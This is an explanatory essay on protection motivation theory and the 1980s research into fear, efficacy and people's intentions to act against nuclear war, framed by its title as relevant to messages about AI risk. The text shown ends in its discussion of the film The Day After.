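# Fear, efficacy and the intention to act against nuclear war: the 1980s studies and their use for messages about AI risk

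## Why did psychologists use a theory of fear appeals to study action against nuclear war?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to take a recommended action. Health campaigns use them constantly, as when a leaflet describes lung cancer and then urges the reader to stop smoking. The American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory (PMT) in 1975 to explain when such messages work. In PMT, a person's intention to act depends on two appraisals, one of the threat and one of the recommended response. During the nuclear alarm of the 1980s, some social psychologists extended the theory from health to politics to study why so few of the people who dreaded nuclear war did anything to prevent it. The same question arises for anyone who writes about a danger on that scale, including the risks of advanced AI.

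Susan Fiske, a social psychologist then at the University of Massachusetts, set out the puzzle most fully in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She drew on more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Most were surveys of American adults, and the rest were questionnaires and a few experiments with college students.

Americans in these surveys did not think nuclear war was certain. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one third, on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one half. The average person called nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years. These answers are roughly consistent, since a one-third chance spread evenly over forty years is just under 10 percent a decade.

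By 1983 about 70 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from some 40 percent in the 1950s. In the early 1950s a clear majority had believed that the military could protect them or at least prevent heavy damage, but that confidence had since gone. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person told Fiske's telephone interviewers. Americans also came close to agreeing on policy. In one study 77 percent supported a mutual freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals, and support varied little with sex, age, income or education.

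Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing" about the threat of nuclear war. They did not write to newspapers or Congress, join or fund campaign organisations, or sign petitions. They did not even worry much, even though Fiske multiplied the odds of war by the odds of dying in it and concluded that Americans put their own chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Each of the two lifetime estimates comes from a single city, and Fiske acknowledged relying on many unpublished manuscripts and conference papers. But bleak expectations, strong support for a freeze and almost no activity appeared in enough different samples that nobody in the debate disputed the pattern, though they disagreed about the reason for it.

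### Numbed, or merely resigned?

One explanation came from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s and later worked with Vietnam veterans. In both groups he saw people who had shut down emotionally, a condition he called psychic numbing. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview published just after Lifton's death, defines it as "the inability or disinclination to feel". Lifton thought something similar happened to people who had never been near a bomb. When he discussed the war in Ukraine with Carroll in 2022, he said the public was calm because the mind instinctively shies away from destruction on such an unprecedented scale.

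People who are numb in this sense know about the danger but do not feel it, so they are neither ignorant of it nor quite in denial. In another interview, Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton reasoned that denial can no longer be complete, because part of the mind still registers that a nuclear holocaust is possible.

Lifton also thought that governments and experts contributed to the numbing. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) listed comforting illusions of the period, such as the idea that a nuclear war would stay limited or that shelters would save people. He also described an expert panel that the National Security Council and the civil defence agency convened in 1956. The panel, in which psychiatrists and other physicians were prominent, advised calm discussion with fewer images of disaster. Its members openly argued that dwelling on annihilation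 made the public want to avoid nuclear war whatever it took, and so weakened support for policies that risked one. Officials did little with the advice, but it shows that the people in charge of civil defence regarded public fear as a political force and wanted to reduce it.

If numbing was the problem, the remedy was for people to feel the danger again, preferably together. In *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), Lifton found hope in growing public awareness, which was strengthening the movement against nuclear arms. In the conversation with Carroll, he wanted people to feel enough fear to act but not so much that it overwhelmed them.

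Fiske had a simpler explanation for people's inaction. Most people, most of the time, pay little attention to politics and do nothing political beyond voting, if they vote, and they treated nuclear war the same way. Fiske also saw no evidence that ordinary people expected their actions to have consequences, and thought they might well be right, because one person's activity hardly makes a difference and some foreign policy analysts held that even public opinion as a whole seldom moves governments on such matters. Someone who accepts those premises can rationally do nothing about nuclear war even if they expect to die in one.

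Fiske also warned colleagues that psychologists who cared deeply about nuclear weapons were prone to assume that everyone else cared as much and had buried the feeling, an error social psychologists call false consensus. Fiske repeated the point a year later in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) and cautioned against insisting that nuclear war ought to be different from other political issues.

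The evidence at the time could not settle whether people had numbed a deep fear of nuclear war or had never felt one. Clinical interviews found deep-seated dread, but the patients were not typical, and some had sought out therapists known as peace activists. Surveys reached ordinary people but did not probe deeply, and both kinds of respondent would give the same answer about worry. Fiske wanted in-depth interviews with a representative sample and reported that apparently nobody had done them.

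A preliminary survey by Hamilton and colleagues, which Fiske cited, suggests that there may have been several causes where both sides were looking for one. Hamilton and colleagues grouped people by their stance towards nuclear war. "Romanticists" trusted human goodness to prevent it and felt little anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" also felt little anxiety, but they thought war was quite possible and that no one could prevent it, and they resolved to do some good in the meantime. Only the "disarmists" thought and worried about it a great deal. Low worry could therefore accompany either optimism or despair, and a message that moved fatalists might have no effect on romanticists.

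The two explanations are also less opposed than they look. As Fiske noted, writers who spoke of numbing and denial often traced them to feelings of helplessness, and a person who can do nothing about a danger has a good reason not to dwell on it. The two camps also gave similar practical advice. *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, offered peace activists ways to talk about the bomb without deepening the numbness, and recommended anger, love, hope and action. Fiske advised campaigners to pair any frightening message with an action that people would see as politically effective and within an ordinary person's ability.

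Those two conditions are almost exactly two of the beliefs in PMT, which is a large part of why the theory appealed to people who studied nuclear attitudes. It separated beliefs about how bad the event would be, how likely it was, whether the action would work and whether one could take it. Researchers could measure each belief with a questionnaire and see which ones went with a willingness to act. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan did this for antinuclear intentions in a 1986 study, which Fiske cited before it was published.

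### How protection motivation theory works

Earlier research on fear appeals had concentrated on fear itself and how much of it a message should arouse. Rogers (1975) proposed that fear appeals change people's minds through the beliefs they produce, rather than through fear. In this account, a fear appeal has three components, which are how noxious the event is, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response protects against it. The corresponding beliefs are perceived severity, perceived probability (which PMT also calls vulnerability) and response efficacy, the belief that a given action would reduce the danger.

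In the first version of the theory the three multiply:

*protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy*

Researchers measure protection motivation as an intention rather than a feeling. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, treat protection motivation and intention as equivalent.

Multiplying the beliefs means that if any one of them is zero, motivation is zero too. Someone who thinks nuclear war is impossible has no reason to march against it, however terrible it would be, and neither does someone who is sure that marching achieves nothing. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), a review of how health researchers define and measure that belief, traces the product rule to this reasoning. Rogers took the general form from expectancy-value theories, in which people weigh how much an outcome matters to them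 against how likely it is.

The data did not oblige, and in 1983 Rogers published a revision. It had three new parts. The most important was self-efficacy, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura: the belief that one is able to carry out the action. It is easy to confuse with response efficacy, and smoking shows the difference. A smoker can be certain that quitting would protect her lungs and equally certain that she will never manage to quit. The other two additions pull against action. One is the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the pleasure of the cigarette, and the other is the costs of the response, such as the craving that follows the last one. In outline:

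*threat appraisal = (severity + probability) − rewards of inaction*

*coping appraisal = (response efficacy + self-efficacy) − costs of the response*

The other change is the plus signs. According to the National Cancer Institute, Rogers stopped multiplying severity by probability for lack of evidence, but still expected the two appraisals to interact. That is, a threat's effect on someone's intentions would depend on what that person believes about the response. The advice to pair fear with action relies on this interaction, which researchers have not tested nearly enough. Four decades later, Balla and Hagger still list the need for wider tests of it among the field's open problems.

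In the nuclear case, severity is how terrible a war would be and probability is how likely it is. Response efficacy is whether an action, such as a campaign for a freeze, would make war less likely, and self-efficacy is whether a person could do what is needed, such as write a letter or speak at a meeting. Doing nothing has rewards, such as free time and peace of mind. Acting takes time and money, and may cause some awkwardness with neighbours. For a modest act like signing a petition, self-efficacy can hardly be the obstacle, because nearly everyone is able to sign one. If an efficacy belief was holding back the people in Fiske's surveys, it was more likely the belief that the petition would change nothing.

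Fear has only a minor part in the revised theory, where it works indirectly, through judgments of severity and probability. A calm person who rates both high is therefore as prepared to act as a frightened one, so the low level of worry that puzzled observers in the 1980s does not by itself explain inaction. In PMT, numbing is a maladaptive response. Balla and Hagger's examples of such responses are distraction, suppressed emotion, avoidance and denial, all of which relieve distress without reducing the danger. Researchers could in principle have used PMT to test Lifton's explanation alongside Fiske's, but few studies of any subject have measured these responses. Kim Witte gave them much more weight in 1992 in a successor theory, the extended parallel process model (EPPM).

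### The experiment with smokers

The case for adding self-efficacy rests on an experiment that James Maddux and Rogers reported in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (1983). They gave 153 undergraduate smokers bogus essays that looked educational. The essays made different claims about how likely smoking was to damage the reader's health, how serious the damage would be, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and how able the reader was to control the habit. The students then reported whether they intended to stop smoking.

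Essays that presented the harm as more probable, or quitting as more effective, strengthened those intentions. Self-efficacy also had a direct effect. The summary of the results includes no such effect for severity. Perhaps student smokers in 1983 already considered lung cancer extremely severe, so the essays could do little to change their view.

Self-efficacy also interacted with both probability and the effectiveness of quitting, but in a way that fits poorly with the original theory. Under a product rule, the more effective someone thinks quitting is, the more it should matter that they feel able to quit. Maddux and Rogers called the interaction "sub-additive", meaning that the beliefs together did less than the sum of their separate effects. A high value on one belief partly made up for a low value on another. They explained this by two strategies that people might use under threat,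 "precaution" and "hyperdefensiveness". Judging by the labels, people may take a workable precaution even when the odds of harm are low, or try any defence, even a doubtful one, when the odds look high.

The result is neat, but the study was small. Even with two levels each, four factors make sixteen combinations, which leaves fewer than ten students for each. That is tolerable for testing one belief at a time, since each comparison can split the sample roughly in half, but it is a small number for working out how three beliefs combine. The study also measured stated intentions, and many smokers who intend to stop are still smoking a year later.

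### What the arithmetic implies

Whether beliefs multiply or add determines which belief a message should try to change. In an invented example, someone rates the severity of nuclear war at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, its probability at 0.3, and the response efficacy of a freeze campaign at 0.2. The product is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.057. The table shows the result of changing one belief at a time, first under the product rule and then under a simple sum. The two columns are on different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

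| Beliefs | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.057 | 1.45 |
| Severity raised to 1 | 0.060 | 1.50 |
| Response efficacy doubled to 0.4 | 0.114 | 1.65 |
| Probability doubled to 0.6 | 0.114 | 1.75 |
| Response efficacy reduced to 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

A message that persuades this person that nuclear war would be as bad as anything could be has almost no effect, because she very nearly thought so already. Doubling either response efficacy or the probability doubles the product, so the product rule doesn't give efficacy any special weight. The product can rise substantially only through a belief that has room to rise, and in this example, as in the surveys, severity has hardly any room.

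The results are slightly different when each belief rises by the same small amount instead of doubling. Under the product rule, the gain from a small increase in one belief is the size of the increase times the other two beliefs. Raising response efficacy by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.0029. The same increase adds 0.0019 for probability and only 0.0006 for severity. Effort therefore achieves most when it goes into raising the lowest belief, provided that belief is no harder to change than the others. Hopelessness about politics may be very hard to change.

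Under the additive rule, raising any belief by 0.01 adds the same amount to motivation, whatever the levels of the beliefs. Severity still adds little in the table, but only because it can't rise above 1. The two rules differ most in the bottom row. A person who is convinced that nothing can be done has no motivation under the product rule, however afraid she is. Under the sum she loses only 0.2 of her 1.45, and a scarier message could make up the difference. Real additive models also give each belief a weight, which researchers estimate from data. If efficacy turned out to have a larger weight than severity, that would be a finding about people, because the formula doesn't require it.

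In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) gave 89 undergraduates descriptions of a hypothetical danger, varying how noxious and how probable it was and how effective the response would be. All three factors raised the students' intentions to act. Their effects were additive, and Rogers found no support for a multiplicative rule. Rogers also remarked that people are highly logical about a hypothetical danger and less so about a real one, which limits how far the result applies to a public facing a real nuclear threat.

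Later work has reopened the question. A National Cancer Institute review cites the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who found that severity and vulnerability multiply, but only where people judged the event less likely than not. Weinstein also pointed out that a product is hard to detect by comparing groups in a study with fewer than 400 participants, and Maddux and Rogers had 153. The Institute concludes that how these beliefs combine is still an empirical question, which seems right. The usual scales also run from 1 to 7, with no zero, so they cannot record a person with no hope at all, the case where the rules' predictions differ most.

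### From the clinic to politics

Rogers built the theory for dangers that a person can escape alone. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. A letter to a senator lowers the risk of nuclear war only if thousands of other people write too, the senators take notice, the government changes course and, for a mutual freeze, the Soviet government agrees. If all of that happens, people who didn't write are as safe as those who did.

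For action against nuclear war, response efficacy therefore includes two beliefs that a smoker never needs to distinguish, that the campaign would work and that one's own part in it matters. The woman in the invented example rated the campaign at 0.2. She might rate her own letter at one in a million, and then the product falls to about 0.0000003, which is effectively zero. Yet some people did write letters. They may have judged the campaign rather than the letter, acted from duty, or enjoyed the company. Researchers who studied activists later separated several kinds of efficacy for this reason.

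One reply to the arithmetic is that the severity of a nuclear war includes the deaths of other people. Health questionnaires usually treat the respondent's own death as the worst outcome, and the National Cancer Institute considers it a major weakness if severity questions do not ask about consequences for the respondent personally. But if a nuclear war would kill 200 million people, reducing its probability by one in a million would save 200 lives on average, which is ample reason to write a letter. A severity scale that stops at 1 cannot represent those deaths. Fiske's caution against confusing the size of the event with "the realistic possibility of affecting its occurrence" applies to this argument, because the one in a million is a guess and the true figure could be a hundred times smaller.

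Doctors know that giving up smoking reduces the risk of cancer, so they can truthfully say so in a leaflet. Fiske thought that no one really knew whether citizen action would help to prevent a nuclear war. Lifton was more hopeful. The cardiologist Yevgeniy Chazov, who headed the Soviet delegation in the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, was a close friend of Mikhail Gorbachev and regularly passed him the movement's papers on what such a war would do to hospitals and their staff. Lifton believed that these papers could have been a major source of Gorbachev's thinking. This is a participant's recollection, and it cannot show what Gorbachev would have done without the papers. But it does describe a way that protest might have mattered, which few Americans who signed petitions could have known about.

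People also disagreed about which action would help. Smokers don't disagree about whether smoking more or less would help them avoid lung cancer, but many Americans believed that more weapons would deter a Soviet attack and so make war less likely. Convincing such a person that the danger was grave and that citizens could influence it might have led them to support the arms build-up.

Perceived probability is also harder to interpret in politics. Health researchers can ask a smoker how likely she is to get cancer if she keeps smoking. The National Cancer Institute recommends stating this kind of condition in questions about severity, because people who already take precautions may rightly think the disease threatens them less. Surveys about nuclear war seldom stated such a condition, so an activist who trusted the movement to succeed could reasonably call war unlikely. Fiske recognized this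 difficulty and found mixed evidence on whether activists thought war more probable than other people did. A survey taken at one point in time may find no link between perceived probability and activism even if activists joined because they feared a likely war.

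## Did efficacy beliefs predict intentions better than severity did?

The PMT study by Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) is the obvious place to check the common summary of the nuclear studies, that beliefs about efficacy mattered more than beliefs about severity. Fiske's account of the results differs from that summary, though she described them only in words, without the sample size or coefficients.

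In that account, two pairs of beliefs, one from each half of PMT, predicted an intention to become involved in antinuclear activity. One pair was a sense of personal political capability together with a belief that political action works, which correspond to self-efficacy and response efficacy. The other, on the threat side of the theory, was high perceived severity together with high perceived likelihood. Fiske called the severity and likelihood pair "a good predictor" and the correlation between political efficacy and intention "substantial by social science standards", but these descriptions don't show which was stronger. She did write that action "first depends on people's sense of efficacy", though there she was summarizing all the research on activists, most of which did not use PMT.

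If Wolf, Gregory and Stephan added severity to likelihood, each belief may have contributed separately, as in Rogers's 1983 revision of the theory, whereas multiplying them would fit his original product rule. Because the product correlates with both severity and likelihood, a researcher has to include all three in the same analysis to learn whether the product adds anything. Fiske's summary doesn't include these details.

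Likelihood alone may also explain the result. Americans disagreed widely about the probability of nuclear war. In a 1983 Gallup poll that Fiske cited, roughly a quarter thought it very unlikely within ten years, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, and the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. They disagreed much less about how bad it would be. Suppose that 90 percent of people rate the severity as high, that half rate the likelihood as high, and that the two answers are unrelated. Then 45 percent rate both as high, and they make up nine tenths of everyone who thinks war is likely. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation. In this example, rating both as high has a correlation of 0.90 with thinking war likely and only 0.30 with thinking it severe. A researcher who used the combination would mostly be measuring likelihood.

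Fiske's account suggests that severity may have mattered in combination with probability. It does not show that severity failed to predict intentions, or that efficacy predicted them better.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Even a published ranking would have been hard to interpret, because a correlation depends on how much people's answers differ. It measures whether people who score higher on one question also tend to score higher on another. If every respondent gave nuclear war the maximum rating for severity, there would be no lower scorers to compare them with, and the survey could not show any link between severity and the intention to act. If most respondents gave the same answer, the correlation would be weakened, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

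A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let *r* be the correlation in a population with a full range of opinion, and let *u* be the spread of answers in the actual sample as a fraction of the full spread, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The correlation in the sample is then

*r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

The formula assumes that intentions rise in a straight line with severity. If both are measured so that their standard deviations are 1 when opinion is fully varied, the slope of that line is *r*. Severity then accounts for *r²* of the variance in intentions (the square of the standard deviation), and everything else accounts for the remaining 1 − *r²*. If the standard deviation of severity shrinks to *u* while the slope and the remaining variance stay the same, severity contributes only *r²u²*, and the new standard deviation of intentions is the square root in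 the formula. A correlation is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of severity and divided by that of intentions, so *r′* is *ru* divided by that square root.

If the true correlation is 0.40 and the spread is 40 percent of normal, the correlation in the sample is (0.40 × 0.4) / √(1 − 0.40² + 0.40² × 0.4²) = 0.16 / 0.93, or about 0.17. With 60 percent of the normal spread it would be 0.25, and with 20 percent it would be 0.09.

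A spread of 40 percent doesn't require extraordinary agreement. When people use all seven points of a scale equally often, the standard deviation is 2. If four people in five choose 7 and the fifth chooses 5, it is 0.8, which is 40 percent of 2. The 0.4 is an illustration, because no source gives the true figure for nuclear severity. Opinion was not unanimous, since about 30 percent of Americans in 1983 did not rate their chances of survival as poor.

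This matters most when severity is compared with efficacy. Suppose that one extra point of severity and one extra point of efficacy strengthen intentions by the same amount, and that each correlates 0.40 with intentions when opinions on both vary widely. If people then mostly agreed about severity but still disagreed about efficacy, a survey might find a correlation of 0.17 for severity and about 0.43 for efficacy. The efficacy correlation rises slightly because differences in severity now add less to the variation in intentions. Someone who treated those correlations as effect sizes would wrongly conclude that efficacy was more than twice as important.

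Imperfect questionnaires make the problem worse. Every scale picks up some random error from ambiguous wording or careless answers. Suppose that error makes up a tenth of the variance in scores when opinions vary fully, which is good by the standards of attitude research. If real agreement then cuts the standard deviation of scores to 40 percent of its former size, the variance falls to 0.16 of what it was. The error stays the same size, so it now accounts for 0.10 of that 0.16, more than half of the variance. The same starting correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.07.

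Such weak correlations are easy to miss in small samples. A researcher needs about 47 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 at the usual significance level, and about 260 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.17. In a study of a hundred students, severity could easily be "not significant" even if it had a moderate effect on everyone.

This doesn't prove that severity has an effect. If the true correlation is zero, restricting the range leaves it at zero. The formula also assumes a linear relationship, but severity may work more like a threshold. Once people believe a danger is bad enough to bother about, believing it is even worse may not motivate them further. Still, a weak correlation among people who nearly all agree about severity is poor evidence against such an effect. Better evidence comes from situations where severity varies, such as Rogers's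 1985 experiment with a hypothetical danger, in which greater severity raised students' intentions to act.

Severity ratings may also miss differences that matter. Two people can both rate nuclear war 7 on a seven-point scale, while one has a vague idea of ruin and the other pictures screaming people and burning buildings. Fiske found that such concrete images were associated with antinuclear action, and thought the images came from having the subject constantly in mind.

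### A sample with more disagreement

Researchers can get round this agreement by recruiting people who are likely to disagree. Darland's master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (1985), compared 34 activists with 59 nonactivists. Most of the activists came from local peace groups, including a chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility. Of the nonactivists, 39 were students on a psychology course about social movements. Both groups filled in a questionnaire that included a 15-item activism scale. Responses to each item ranged from "would never do it" to "have done regularly", so the scale mixes willingness with past behaviour.

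The table gives the average answer per question and the correlation of each belief with activism. The averages are Darland's scale totals divided by the number of questions.

| Belief | Activists | Nonactivists | Range of answers | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 to 6 | 0.66 |
| Severity, broad scale | 6.3 | 5.3 | 1 to 7 | 0.57 |
| Efficacy | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1 to 7 | 0.50 |
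| Extent of destruction | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0 to 4 | 0.34 |

On the broad scale, severity had a higher correlation with activism than efficacy did, which is the reverse of the usual summary. But that scale measured more than severity. Besides whether a war could end the human race, it covered whether respondents got angry at talk of a winnable nuclear war and whether nuclear weapons offended their deepest moral beliefs. A supporter of deterrence could expect a war to kill everyone and still score low on the questions about anger and morality. The plainer scale covered matters such as how long radiation would last and how long the country would take to recover its standard of living. Its correlation with activism was only 0.34, lower than that of efficacy.

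The plain scale is also the most exposed to range restriction, because even the nonactivists averaged 3.1 out of 4, which left the activists little room to score higher. Efficacy scores had far more room to vary in both groups. The correlations are also imprecise because the sample was only 93 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.33 to 0.64 for efficacy and about 0.15 to 0.51 for extent of destruction. For both reasons, the thesis cannot establish which belief mattered more.

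The sample also has the opposite problem to range restriction. Activists made up 37 percent of it, while Darland put attendance at the June 1982 disarmament march in New York at about three quarters of a million, perhaps a third of one percent of the American population. Activism therefore varies much more in the sample than among the public, and this inflates correlations. By the same formula, a spread one and a half times normal raises a correlation of 0.40 to 0.55. So all four of Darland's correlations are probably higher than a survey of the general public would give.

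Eleven of Darland's scales, ranging from political participation to disagreement with government policy, were also correlated with one another (0.48 on average), and a single dimension accounted for 84 percent of the variance they shared. People who thought war likely also tended to think it terrible, to feel effective and to oppose the arms build-up. In such a sample, each belief predicts activism partly because it is correlated with the others. The efficacy scale also included a question about whether nuclear war was inevitable, which is hard to separate from a question about its likelihood.

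### Efficacy did not always predict action either

*Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, which surveyed 140 adults about the nuclear arms race, also found a role for both sides of PMT. Perceived threat and the belief that particular tactics work both distinguished peace activists from inactive people. Perceived skill did not, although it distinguished environmental activists in a parallel survey. This fits the earlier suspicion that few people stayed out of the peace movement because they thought they lacked the skill for actions like signing a petition.

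General political efficacy, the belief that one can influence government, did not consistently predict antinuclear activism in the studies that Schatz (1991) reviewed in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*. Tyler and McGraw found a positive relation. So did Watanabe and Milburn, though they measured efficacy with a single question. Locatelli and Holt found one in a pilot study but not in their main study, and Fox and Schofield found none. Schatz thought many of the measures were too general to predict action on one issue.

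*The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (2000) provides even less support for efficacy as a predictor. Participants answered questions about their antinuclear attitudes, how far other people would support them in taking action, and efficacy. They then reported their intentions and had several opportunities to act. Attitudes predicted both intentions and behaviour, but efficacy predicted neither.

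The apparent contradiction with Wolf, Gregory and Stephan may arise because the analysis included both attitudes and efficacy as predictors. Attitudes towards specific actions predicted better than attitudes towards nuclear weapons in general, and someone's attitude to writing a letter to Congress probably depends in part on whether she thinks letters work. If believing an action works makes people favour it, and favouring it makes them intend it, then efficacy may add nothing to the prediction once attitude is included, even though it indirectly causes the intention. Alternatively, efficacy may have mattered less than Fiske thought. The results alone don't show which explanation is right.

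The same problem affects comparisons between efficacy and severity. A regression coefficient estimates the link between one belief and intentions while holding the other beliefs constant, so it depends on which other beliefs the researcher included. Schatz noted that one study by McClenney and Allbright used a "Power" scale that merged nuclear efficacy with a feeling of responsibility for reducing the risk of war. The scale predicted intentions, but that result doesn't show whether people intended to act because they thought they could make a difference or because they thought they ought to try.

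### Predicting an intention and changing one

People deciding what to put in a message need to know how intentions would change if a belief changed, which a survey of existing beliefs doesn't show. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but it doesn't predict which houses burn, because every house contains it. Severity may have played a similar part in the antinuclear movement. Activists and their inactive neighbours mostly agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so that belief could not explain why some marched and others stayed at home. The movement could still have depended on it, since far fewer Americans would presumably have joined if they had believed that a nuclear war would be no worse than a bad flood.

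The distinction made little practical difference to a campaigner against nuclear war in 1985, because people's ratings of its severity could hardly have gone higher. But it matters a lot when people dispute how severe a danger is, and in that case the correlations from the nuclear war studies give no reason to leave severity out of a message.

A strong correlation can overstate how much efficacy beliefs influence intentions. Someone who has marched and enjoyed it may come to believe that marching works, so activism can produce efficacy beliefs as well as result from them. People who have already decided to act may also say that action is effective because it would be odd to say anything else. A third factor, such as political experience, can also produce both the belief and the intention. Fiske reported that antinuclear activists tended to be active in other political causes too. Years of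 such involvement could give a person both a sense of influence and a readiness to campaign about nuclear weapons. A leaflet telling an uninvolved person that citizens have influence would supply the belief but not the experience, so it might not make that person readier to campaign.

Timing can rule out one of these explanations. Lee and Schofield (1989), whose study Schatz described, looked at whether people later signed a petition for the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm together. Those who believed they could help reduce the threat of nuclear war were more likely to sign. Because the belief came first, signing cannot have caused it. But earlier activism could have caused both, and signing a petition is one of the easiest political actions to take.

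Self-selection can also distort results. In the thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about a nuclear attack. Someone who had only compared viewers with nonviewers afterwards might have concluded that the film gave viewers their sense of control.

An experiment avoids these problems by assigning messages at random. Maddux and Rogers randomly assigned the essays they gave to smokers, so any systematic difference in intentions had to come from the essays. Fiske advised pairing fear with a workable action, calling this "one clear message of existing data" and citing Wolf, Gregory and Stephan. Her advice needs experimental evidence. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan found that people who felt effective were more ready to act, which makes the advice plausible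 but doesn't show whether a message can make people feel effective, or whether they would then do more.

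## What happened when researchers or a film raised fear, salience or efficacy?

*Issue Salience, Perceived Efficacy and Perceived Risk* (Fox and Schofield, 1989) reports an experiment with 111 students. The researchers varied the salience of nuclear war, meaning how much it was on a student's mind, and whether the risk came across as personal. They also measured how effective the students felt and treated high and low efficacy as a third factor in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The students reported their intentions to act against nuclear war and could sign a real petition.

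Greater salience strengthened intentions and led more students to sign. Making the risk personal affected intentions but not signing. Students who felt effective were more likely to sign than those who felt ineffective, but averaged over the other two factors, they reported no stronger intentions.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about efficacy than about salience. Fox and Schofield controlled which students were prompted to think about nuclear war, so they can conclude that salience caused the extra signatures. They did not control which students felt effective, and something else about those students, such as political experience, may explain both the belief and the signature. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that a message that raised efficacy would have produced more signatures.

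It is also odd that efficacy was associated with the act and not with the intention, because in PMT beliefs affect behaviour through intentions. Perhaps stating an intention takes so little effort that people don't consider whether the action would work until someone asks them to take it. The analysis may also have contributed, because sorting people into high and low groups discards the differences within each group. A split at the midpoint typically weakens a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.32. The pattern may also be due to chance. Each of the eight combinations of conditions had about 14 students, too few to show whether a personal risk motivates only people who feel effective, which is the kind of interaction Rogers expected.

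The petition study that Schatz credited to "Lee and Schofield" is probably the experiment in *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*, whose first author is Lee Fox-Cardamone, cited by forename. If so, the two references are one piece of evidence. Schatz adds that general political efficacy was not associated with signing.

### A frightening message, for men and for women

McClenney and Neiss (1989) tried to raise efficacy in the second of the three studies they reported, an experiment about nuclear arms control. Some people received a message meant to frighten them, some a message meant to make them feel effective, and some plain information. The researchers then measured what people remembered, what they intended to do and whether they took political action. The three studies also make up the University of Connecticut thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*.

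The frightening message made women more likely to act, but men who received it were less likely to act than men who received either of the other messages. A researcher who ignored sex might have found no overall effect, because the changes in men and women could cancel out. For example, if 30 percent of people act after plain information, and fear raises this to 40 percent among women and lowers it to 20 percent among men, then 30 percent of an audience that is half male will still act.

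McClenney and Neiss attributed the difference between men and women to how men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response. Presumably, a man who has learned not to give in to fear resists a frightening message. This is plausible, but sex is a poor measure of that learned response because men and women differed in other relevant ways. Fiske reported that men were consistently, though not dramatically, more accepting than women of the use of nuclear weapons. Greater faith in weapons, rather than machismo, might lead a frightened man to see less point in arms control. However, men and women supported a mutual freeze about equally, which counts against this alternative. A better test would measure how strongly each man believed that he shouldn't give in to fear, and check whether the men who believed it most strongly were the most likely to resist the message.

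The difference may also be a chance result. Besides sex, the research covered five characteristics that might change how people responded: denial, a sense of control, a sense of responsibility, belief that one could survive a nuclear war, and spiritual orientation. With three outcomes (memory, intentions and action), that makes 18 possible comparisons between groups. If no real difference existed and each test had the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. The outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat, and sex is an obvious characteristic to check. But chance could also explain why men and women moved in opposite directions. When a message has no effect on average, an accidental difference between two groups of similar size will tend to show one group rising and the other falling.

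Repeating the experiment would have settled the matter, but researchers in nuclear psychology have seldom done this. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, mapped 256 articles from the decades after the Cold War and found only limited signs that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies. Until someone replicates the result, it seems unwise to write separate messages for men and women based on it.

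The experiment is more useful as a check on efficacy messages, but it offers them little support. The summary of the results mentions no advantage for the efficacy message over plain information in either sex. Each participant received only one of the three messages, so the experiment could not test Fiske's advice to combine a frightening message with an efficacy message.

People who showed less denial were more likely to act, and so were people who said they intended to. The third study, a statistical model of the same experimental data, linked intentions directly to denial and to a sense of power over political events. Lifton would have expected the link with denial, and Fiske the link with power. But the model describes how people's beliefs were correlated, so it has the same weakness as the efficacy result in the petition experiment. It is also hard to reconcile with that experiment,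 where efficacy had no overall link with intentions.

### A threat on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. Farmers, doctors, students and airmen go about their lives until the missiles arrive. Several of the main characters survive the attack but then die of radiation sickness or violence. No character takes a political position. In the last scene a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger comforts him.

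The broadcast looks like a natural test of how people respond when they are shown a terrible threat and no remedy. The film dwelt on how severe a nuclear war would be and, as Fiske noted, did not deal with policy or with whether political action works. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people feeling hopeless and that it ignored the more important question of how to prevent such a catastrophe.

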